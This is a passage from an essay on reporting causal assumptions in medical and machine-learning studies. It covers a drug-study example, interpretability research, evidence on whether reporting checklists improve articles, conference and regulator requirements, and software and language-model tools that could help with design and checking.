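Suppose a model predicts deaths in the drug study from severity and treatment, using the exact death rates. Shuffling severity raises the mean squared error by 0.046, and shuffling treatment raises it by 0.002, so severity is about 21 times as important by this measure. But doctors can change who gets the drug, not how severe the disease was at diagnosis. If the records lacked severity, the drug's importance score would nearly quadruple, to 0.008, although its effect on patients would be the same. An author could then correctly report that "the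 most important predictor of death was use of the drug", and a hospital might respond by withdrawing a drug that helps patients.

Svinin and colleagues describe the same mistake in molecular research. A pattern of gene activity may accurately predict that a tumour will return because the returning tumour produces the pattern, in which case changing the activity of those genes would not help. A gene at the end of a chain of reactions may show the largest difference between patients and healthy people, while a gene near the start, with a smaller difference, would be the better drug target. Some methods try to select likely causes by discarding variables whose association with the outcome is fully explained by other variables, but their selections, like graphs learned from data, are only hypotheses.

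Associations can still be mistaken for causal effects when a study uses causal forests. If a forest splits patients mainly on kidney function, the drug's effect differs between patients with working and failing kidneys. But treating the kidneys might not make the drug work, because kidney failure may only be a marker of some other condition that stops it from working.

### Causal claims about the inside of AI models

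Mechanistic interpretability researchers, who try to explain an AI model's behaviour by its internal parts, also make causal claims. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want them to disclose their identifying assumptions, as economists do.

These studies are mostly experiments rather than observational studies, because researchers change something inside the model and see how its output changes. They can often run the same model on the same input with and without the change, so they see both outcomes, which a doctor can never do for the same patient. The main difficulty is therefore working out exactly what the change did and which explanation it supports. This is closer to a problem with the consistency assumption than to the confounding in the drug study.

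Lin and Liu compare what researchers usually report with what they leave untested:

| Method | What researchers report | What they leave untested |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching: copying internal signals from one run of the model into another | The change in output | Whether the change travelled through a pathway that is normally inactive, and whether other parts also matter |
| Sparse autoencoders: splitting the signals into many "features" and turning one up or down | The change in behaviour | Whether these features are the model's own units or one of many possible ways to split the signals |
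| Causal abstraction: matching parts of the model to variables in a simpler causal model | How well the two match | Whether the match is real or a product of the search |
| Probing with ablation: locating a concept and deleting it | The effect of the deletion | Whether the concept sits in one place and the deletion removed all of it |

Some of these doubts have proved justified. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues showed that patching can produce the expected behaviour through a direction in the model's signals that the behaviour does not normally depend on. In 2025, Leask and colleagues found that about a third of the features in a larger sparse autoencoder were absent from a smaller one trained on the same data, which makes it hard to believe that either had found the model's basic units.

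Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers, deliberately chosen from across the field. None had a section on identifying assumptions, although six discussed them partially, and none included a test that could have falsified an assumption. Five treated a measure of success, such as the change in output, as support for a causal claim without separately stating what the claim assumed, and three did so in part. The two papers that separated the measure from the assumptions were both about how the methods fail.

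In a second audit, two people coded 30 papers. They found no section dedicated to assumptions in any of them, and between 19 and 26 papers substituted a measure of success for an assumption, depending on how the auditors settled disagreements. But the coders worked from titles, abstracts and basic details, so they couldn't know whether the body of a paper had such a section. The smaller audit did search the main text, so it is better evidence on whether papers had one, but it had one coder and ten papers. Agreement in the larger audit was also poor, with a kappa of 0.26 on whether authors disclosed assumptions, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

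The proposed norm has five parts:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal or associational.
2. If it is causal, name the identification strategy.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, provide a test, a sensitivity analysis or a finding that would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if key assumptions failed.

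Lin and Liu respond to the objection that interpretability is engineering, not causal science, by saying that engineers can then avoid causal language. They also expect some authors to fill the section with boilerplate, and want reviewers to look for substance. Their own example shows how easily a reviewer could be unfair, because they fault a 2023 paper for not engaging with a concern about parallel pathways that they credit to Makelov and colleagues, who published it a year later.

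The audits are too weak to show how common the problem is, but the norm doesn't depend on them. The fourth part would also suit medical papers, because it gives authors a way to respond to an assumption they can't test. For example, the drug study's author could say that a chart review would count against exchangeability if it showed that doctors avoided treating frail patients.

### Draft item on the wording of claims

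The drug study's abstract could meet such an item in three sentences: "We asked whether the drug changes the 90-day risk of death. If prescribing depended only on severity, the drug lowered the average risk from 19.0% to 14.4%. If doctors kept the drug from frail patients, the true benefit is smaller."

For each main result, report:

1. in the abstract, whether the question is descriptive, predictive or causal, with the same answer throughout the article;
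2. for a causal result, the estimate in causal words, with the assumptions most likely to fail beside it;
3. for a descriptive or predictive result, what readers can use it for, without advice that would make sense only if the relationship were causal;
4. the meaning of any word that readers could take either way, such as "linked", "predictor", "risk factor" or "impact", or a plainer word in its place;
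5. a table of the main claims, with what each requires, how the authors tested it (or "none") and what finding would refute it;
6. for any ranking of variables by importance, what the score measures, which variables the model had, and a statement that the ranking does not show what would happen if someone changed them;
7. for any recommendation, the claim in the table that supports it.

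## What stands in the way of adoption

The draft items on the estimand, the causal diagram, sensitivity analysis, machine learning and the wording of claims have 39 parts in total. CONSORT 2025 has 30 items, and trialists often omit information that those items cover. Before asking authors for this much more detail, editors will want to know whether checklists improve articles at all.

### Do checklists change articles?

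Most of the evidence is about CONSORT. Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012), in *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*, summarised a Cochrane review of 50 evaluations covering 16,604 randomised trials. In one comparison, trials in journals that endorsed CONSORT were reported more completely than trials in other journals on 25 of 27 measures, and five of these differences were significant at the 1% level. Reports in endorsing journals were 1.81 times as likely to describe adequately how the allocation sequence was hidden and 1.59 times as likely to describe how it was generated, but they described the treatments no better.

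None of these evaluations used randomisation, so they share the weakness of the drug study. Journals chose whether to endorse CONSORT, and those that did may also have had stricter editors and more experienced authors. *Completeness of reporting of randomised controlled trials*, a review of 177 stroke trials, partly addresses this. It found that endorsement was still associated with fuller reporting after adjusting for the journal's impact factor and the publication period. Three of the five people who wrote the Cochrane summary declare that they also led the CONSORT group.

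Before-and-after studies have a similar problem, because a rise in scores proves little if reporting was already improving. *Quality of Reporting and Study Design of CKD Cohort Studies Assessing Mortality* scored 37 articles on kidney disease in older people against STROBE, and the median score was 77.8 before STROBE appeared and 83 afterwards. *Impact of STROBE Statement Publication on Quality of Observational Study Reporting* (Bastuji-Garin, Sbidian and colleagues, 2013) checked for an earlier trend in 456 observational studies from four dermatology journals. The median article adequately reported 48% of the applicable STROBE items in 2004–05, 58% in 2006–07, and 58% in 2008–10, after STROBE came out. Scores were rising by 1.2 points every six months before STROBE was published, and that trend did not change significantly afterwards.

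Several of the worst-reported items in the dermatology journals matter for causal claims. Only 16% of articles adequately reported their statistical methods, which include the control of confounding and any sensitivity analyses, and 27% described their efforts to address bias. By contrast, 88% gave the scientific background.

Several randomised trials have tested ways to get people to follow reporting guidelines. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) tested a request from the journal *PLOS ONE* for a completed checklist, made for about half the animal studies in the trial. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) tested an email to reviewers that listed ten important and often neglected items and asked them to look for these in the manuscript.

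Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, tested a more demanding intervention at *BMJ Open*. A researcher who knew CONSORT well checked each manuscript against eight core items and wrote specific requests, such as naming the exact method that generated the random sequence. The editor sent these requests to the authors with the peer reviews. Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025), in *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, gave authors a writing template with the guideline built in, and only recommended a guideline to the control group.

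| Trial | Who got help | Sample | Reporting with the help | Reporting without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair and colleagues | Authors, asked for a checklist | 1,689 submitted manuscripts | None fully compliant | None fully compliant |
| Speich and colleagues, trial reports | Reviewers, reminded of ten items | 243 published articles | 69.3% of items | 66.6% of items |
| Speich and colleagues, trial protocols | Reviewers, reminded of ten items | 178 published articles | 46.1% of items | 45.6% of items |
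| Blanco and colleagues | Authors, sent an expert's requests | 24 manuscripts | 7.0 of 8 items | 5.7 of 8 items |
| Struthers and colleagues | Authors, given a template | 37 manuscripts from 130 authors | 57% of items | 50% of items |

Only the expert's requests made a statistically significant difference to the main outcome. Full compliance was a strict standard for the animal studies, but only one of the 38 subitems improved, the one on how the animals were kept. *PLOS ONE* did not compare the completed checklists with the manuscripts. Judging by the confidence intervals, the reminders to reviewers could have raised reporting by at most about 8 percentage points. The template trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, since fewer than a third of the authors sent in a manuscript. The *BMJ Open* trial was also small, and the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.6 items.

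Wang, Wolfram and Gilbert (2024), in *Endorsements of five reporting guidelines for biomedical research by journals*, describe two earlier experiments by Cobo and colleagues. In the first, suggesting that reviewers use a guideline had no significant effect, but adding a statistical reviewer improved manuscripts. In the second, extra reviews based on guidelines such as STROBE seemed to help, though less than the investigators had hoped. Hair and colleagues cite a non-randomised comparison in which reporting improved at ten *Nature* journals that required authors to complete a checklist when they first revised a paper.

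So authors seem to add missing information when someone who understands the guideline tells them exactly what is missing and the editor wants it. But the researcher at *BMJ Open* spent an average of 87 minutes on each manuscript, or about 11 minutes per item. At that rate, checking the 39 parts of the draft items would take about seven hours per manuscript. Judging whether an author has justified leaving an arrow out of a causal diagram also probably takes longer than looking for a randomisation method.

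### Too many guidelines

Wang and colleagues counted 606 guidelines in the EQUATOR Network's catalogue as of January 2024, and *Core concepts in statistics and research methods. Part 2* puts the number for observational research at more than 200. If the drug study emulates a trial, uses hospital records and fits a causal forest, its author could reasonably consult STROBE, RECORD, RECORD-PE, the recommendations on propensity scores, TARGET and parts of TRIPOD+AI.

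Authors struggle with much simpler choices of guideline. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which most authors could not identify the right guideline even when prompted. In *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported* (2018), Blanco, Biggane and colleagues looked at 12 randomised trials from journals that require a CONSORT checklist. Six needed an extension to CONSORT, for example because they had randomised groups of people, and none of the six used one.

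Struthers and colleagues tried to merge reporting guidelines on authors' behalf but gave up, because combining items from several guidelines made their templates too long and many of the extensions they wanted to include had restrictive licences. A separate checklist for causal machine learning would make the problem worse, while an extension of TARGET would add fewer duplicate items.

### Time and space

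Many authors regard the STROBE checklist as a time-consuming administrative requirement, according to earlier research cited in *Agreement between large language models, human reviewers, and authors* (2026). Reporting a causal study would take more work, and authors might also object that journals limit article length.

Space is probably the smaller problem. The sample statements for the drug study's estimand, diagram and sensitivity analysis total about 250 words, less than a tenth of a 3,000-word article. The target trial table and the details of the algorithms can go in a supplement. Fewer people read supplements, so the doubtful assumption has to stay in the main text.

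The work behind those 250 words takes much longer. The author has to register a diagram, talk to ward doctors and pay someone to audit paper charts for frailty. An author who starts on the checklist the night before submission can do none of this. Struthers and colleagues report a pilot study in which authors received a checklist immediately before submission and made no significant additions to their manuscripts. Guidance on causal assumptions therefore needs to reach researchers while they are planning the study, which is one reason regulators and design software may matter more than journals.

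### Who checks the checklist

More than 600 journals endorsed CONSORT by 2012, but endorsement can mean no more than a sentence in the instructions to authors. Wang and colleagues examined the instructions of 559 biomedical journals from 11 publishers and found that endorsement of five major guidelines was inconsistent. They also cite a survey of 193 surgical journals in which 62% mentioned no reporting guideline and only ten required one.

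In another survey that Wang and colleagues cite, 62% of editors and 67% of reviewers strongly agreed that journals must check and enforce guidelines. But journals may not enforce the rules they have. *BMJ Open* required a CONSORT checklist when the 2020 trial was recruiting, yet four of the 28 otherwise eligible manuscripts that editors sent to reviewers lacked one.

A completed checklist is weak evidence of what an article reports unless someone checks it against the text. Of the 12 trials that Blanco and colleagues examined in 2018, only one both used the right checklist and had reported everything it claimed. Another trial's checklist indicated that the article described how the trialists hid the allocation, but the article described only someone blindly picking a card for each participant. That doesn't show that the allocation stayed hidden or that it came before treatment. *Reporting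 of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* found similar mismatches in animal research, where authors had marked important information on the animals' welfare as "not relevant".

Causal items would be even easier to tick without thought. An author could write "exchangeability: page 7" when page 7 says only "we adjusted for confounders". Blanco and colleagues worry that a completed form may reassure editors and reviewers, in which case a false tick would do more harm than a blank. A checklist should require authors to write out the assumption instead of giving a page number.

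### Reviewers and the two schools

Someone also has to understand what a study reports. Blanco and colleagues describe editors who think that checking guidelines goes beyond a reviewer's role, some of whom fear that reviewers would then say less about a study's importance. Checking causal claims also takes expertise that a reviewer may lack. A cardiologist who reviews the drug study can say whether doctors avoid the drug in frail patients, but may not notice that adjusting for the day-14 marker hides part of the drug's effect.

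Better resources don't seem to solve this, since leading medical journals had peer reviewed and published all the papers in which Deng and Du found mismatches between diagrams and analyses. The experiment with a statistical reviewer suggests that journals should send causal studies to one reviewer who knows the disease and another who knows the methods, but smaller journals may not find enough methods reviewers.

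The rivalry between researchers who use causal diagrams and those who use potential outcomes is probably a lesser obstacle, since a standard can accept either. But a reviewer trained in one approach may not recognise the same assumption when it is stated in the other. Epidemiologists' "exchangeability" and economists' "unconfoundedness" mean much the same thing, so a guideline should describe each assumption in ordinary words as well as name it.

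### The price of admitting a doubt

Suppose two teams analyse the drug records in the same way. One writes that doctors may have avoided the drug in frail patients and that this could explain the whole benefit. The other writes only that it adjusted for severity, age and kidney function. A reviewer can easily cite the first team's sentence as a reason for rejection, but the second team's sentence names no weakness to cite. If authors expect this, they will learn to list their adjustments and leave out the bias that may remain.

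Direct evidence on how often this happens is scarce. The *BMJ Open* trial is slightly reassuring, since fuller reporting went together with acceptance. The 18 manuscripts that survived the first round of review had adequately reported an average of 5.2 of the eight items at submission, compared with 2.7 for the six that editors rejected. But this may not carry over to observational studies, because admitting that frailty is missing from the data makes a study look worse, while describing how a computer generated a random sequence makes a trial look better.

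A compulsory item would reduce the second team's advantage, because readers could see that its paper doesn't address frailty. This works only if editors enforce the item and tell reviewers not to reject a paper merely for answering it honestly. Otherwise authors would have a stronger reason to invent a confident answer.

### Changing methods and stalled projects

Guidelines take years to write, as the latest CONSORT revision did, and methods change faster. A list of approved algorithms would be out of date when it was published. Items on what data analysts used for each model, or how they divided the patients, would stay relevant longer. Even these may need changes for pretrained models that estimate effects, because an analyst who uses one may tune nothing, and readers would need to know what data its developers trained it on.

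One solution is to split the standard in two. The items on the estimand, the assumptions and the start of follow-up apply to every method and could stay fixed for a decade, as the core of STROBE has. A smaller group could revise the machine learning items every year or two.

Projects can also stall, as PRECOG's long delay shows. The EQUATOR Network's *Reporting guidelines under development* explains that developers should check the register before they start and can offer to join an existing group instead of duplicating its work. This is sensible, but a stalled project can then discourage others from starting. The network asks developers to keep their entries up to date and may remove any entry, so it could ask for a progress report each year and mark a project as inactive if nobody replies. Funders could also help by paying for the staff needed to run a Delphi survey and a consensus meeting.

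### What machine learning conferences require

Machine learning researchers publish much of their work at conferences, which can impose a rule on thousands of papers at once. NeurIPS, one of the largest, rejects without review any paper that lacks its checklist. The 2026 checklist has 16 questions and does not count towards the page limit. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and can add a sentence or two of justification. Reviewers see the answers, and the conference publishes them with the paper.

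Answering "no" is generally not grounds for rejection, and NeurIPS had the same rule in 2022. According to the guidelines, authors may fear that reviewers will use complete honesty against them. Under the NeurIPS reviewing guidelines for evaluations and datasets papers, authors should be "rewarded rather than punished" for being open about limitations. ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers on language technology, similarly accepts a justified "no" but rejects submissions that systematically fail to answer.

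None of the 16 questions mentions causal assumptions. The question on limitations comes closest. It encourages authors to name strong assumptions and discuss what would happen if they failed, but its examples are statistical, such as independence and a correctly specified model. Another question requires the full set of assumptions, but only for theoretical results, so an author who ran a causal forest on the hospital records and proved no theorem could answer "not applicable". The questions on data splits, tuning and error bars would cover much of the draft machine learning item.

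REFORMS is a broader checklist for scientists who use machine learning. Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023, *reforms*) present it as the consensus of 19 researchers from several fields. Its 32 items are grouped into eight modules, from study goals to limitations, and none is devoted to causal assumptions. REFORMS covers research that uses a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim, and Kapoor and colleagues say that much of it does not apply to explanatory modelling with traditional statistics. Causal machine learning fits neither description well, because it uses machine learning algorithms but has no test set on which to measure an effect. Researchers who use it could still borrow the items on the population a claim is about and on keeping test data separate from training data.

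Medical checklists have better questions than machine learning checklists, but machine learning enforces its checklists better. A medical checklist usually records where each item appears, and authors have little reason to point out that one is missing. The NeurIPS format allows a justified "no", which suits causal assumptions because "no" is often the true answer. To the question "Do your data contain every variable that you believe affects both treatment and outcome?", the drug study's author could reply: "No. They lack frailty, and our sensitivity analysis shows how much that could matter." The commentary *The STROBE guidelines and the Αristotelian mesotes curve* (2026) argues that strict adherence to STROBE is not always feasible or optimal, and the NeurIPS format allows for that too.

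NeurIPS's rules show that a large conference can make every author answer checklist questions. The results from *PLOS ONE* suggest that the answers may not improve the papers, but NeurIPS has at least one advantage over that experiment, since it tells reviewers to consider the answers in their evaluation.

### What regulators expect

Companies that submit real-world evidence (evidence from routinely collected data) to regulators have a much stronger reason to explain their assumptions than most academics do, because a regulator can keep a drug off the market, while a journal can only reject a paper.

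The FDA's 2023 guidance on using observational evidence in drug decisions encourages companies to discuss a study with the agency early. They should submit a draft protocol and analysis plan before the analysis, and make sure the agency can get the patient-level data. This goes further than any journal checklist, because an official can comment on the choice of confounders before anyone knows the result and can later rerun the analysis.

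Health technology agencies, which advise on whether a health service should pay for a treatment, have similar expectations. The real-world evidence framework that England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) published in 2022 recommends that researchers design studies of treatment effects to emulate a target trial, identify confounders systematically, state their causal assumptions and test how robust their results are to bias. These recommendations cover most of the draft items on design, diagrams and sensitivity analysis.

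Both documents contain only recommendations, so a company can depart from them if it has a good reason. Few companies, though, would want to explain to the FDA why they chose their confounders after seeing the outcomes. This scrutiny is the strongest pressure now in place, but it affects only part of the literature, because most university researchers never submit a study to a regulator. Good documentation in a submission also doesn't guarantee a good article. Regulators ask for the estimand, for example, but trial reports in journals seldom state it. Journals could close some of this gap with little effort by asking for the protocol that the company sent to the regulator.

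### Tools that could lower the cost

Software can give researchers some of the advice that would otherwise come from a methodologist. *Tool for Implementing TArget Trial emulatioN (TITAN)* (Yaacoub, 2026) describes a free online assistant for designing trial emulations. The user first defines the research question and the target trial, then explains how to emulate it with the available data. TITAN gives warnings, particularly when eligibility, treatment assignment and the start of follow-up don't coincide. It then summarizes the trial, the emulation, the possible biases and their solutions.

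These warnings target the kind of mismatch that creates immortal time. The summary could also supply much of the table that TARGET requires. The first version covers only drug studies that emulate a two-arm trial. The developers refined it through two rounds of pilot testing, but no comparative study has yet shown that its users design better studies. It also relies on the information users enter, so it can't account for the doctors having considered frailty if users leave that out.

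*Automated Synthesis and Adversarial Validation of Executable Causal Research Pipelines* (Girshovitz, Zeltzer and Gilad-Bachrach, 2026) goes further and presents ARA, a system that automates the analysis. One AI agent proposes a study protocol and another criticises its assumptions, for at least two rounds. ARA then simulates one dataset in which the assumptions hold and up to three that each violate one of them. The analysis code has to recover the known effect and detect the violations. If it fails, ARA revises the code, up to 12 times.

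Girshovitz and colleagues tested ARA on 33 published cases, each with a precise and a vague version of the question, and compared it with the language model Claude Opus 4.6 writing an analysis script directly. ARA's estimates were not consistently closer to the benchmark figures. The plain model once produced a confidence interval on the wrong side of zero and ARA never did, but that difference is too small to mean much. ARA more often gave no interval. But it often flagged concerns about the protocol, reported a failed diagnostic or described the result as non-causal, while the plain model tended to return a causal estimate without comment.

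That last difference matters more for reporting than the estimates do. A system that writes its assumptions into a protocol before it runs the analysis has already drafted part of the article. But its simulations only test the code. ARA could simulate a hospital where doctors withhold the drug from frail patients, and confirm that a negative control such as hip fractures would reveal this. Somebody still has to look at fracture data from real patients, or ask the doctors, to find out whether this happened in practice.

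Language models might also do the checking that took an expert 87 minutes. *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles* (2025) used one to check articles against CONSORT, and *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials* (2025) tested language models on trials of AI systems, using CONSORT-AI. The rheumatology study that reported authors' impatience with STROBE compared language models with human reviewers and with the authors' own checklists. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* (Tsybulnik, Gillette and Heston, 2026) compared three models on 20 immunology trials. Each model judged 37 points per trial, or 740 in total, which would have taken a person days.

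High accuracy on these tasks would be only partial evidence that a model could check causal reporting. STROBE has no strictly objective criteria and human reviewers often disagree about it, so there is no firm set of correct answers for scoring a model. CONSORT has clearer items, but neither checklist has an item for exchangeability. A model that reliably finds the sentence on random sequences may still misclassify "we adjusted for confounders" as a statement of assumptions. Researchers would need to test models on causal studies that methodologists have already marked, and deliberately include vague statements.

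A better test would be to repeat the *BMJ Open* trial with a language model in the expert's place. The model would draft specific requests, such as "Please say whether doctors considered frailty when prescribing", and an editor would check them briefly before sending them to authors. Blinded assessors would then score the revised manuscripts. If the requests worked as well as the expert's, they would remove almost all of the expert time needed for enforcement, which is its main burden.

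The same models could make box-ticking worse, because an author can ask one to write a plausible paragraph on exchangeability without thinking about it. Items that require checkable facts offer some protection. A model can write that the diagram reflects expert opinion, but it can't supply the registration date, the names of the hospitals whose doctors the author consulted or the number of charts in the audit unless the author has them or makes them up.
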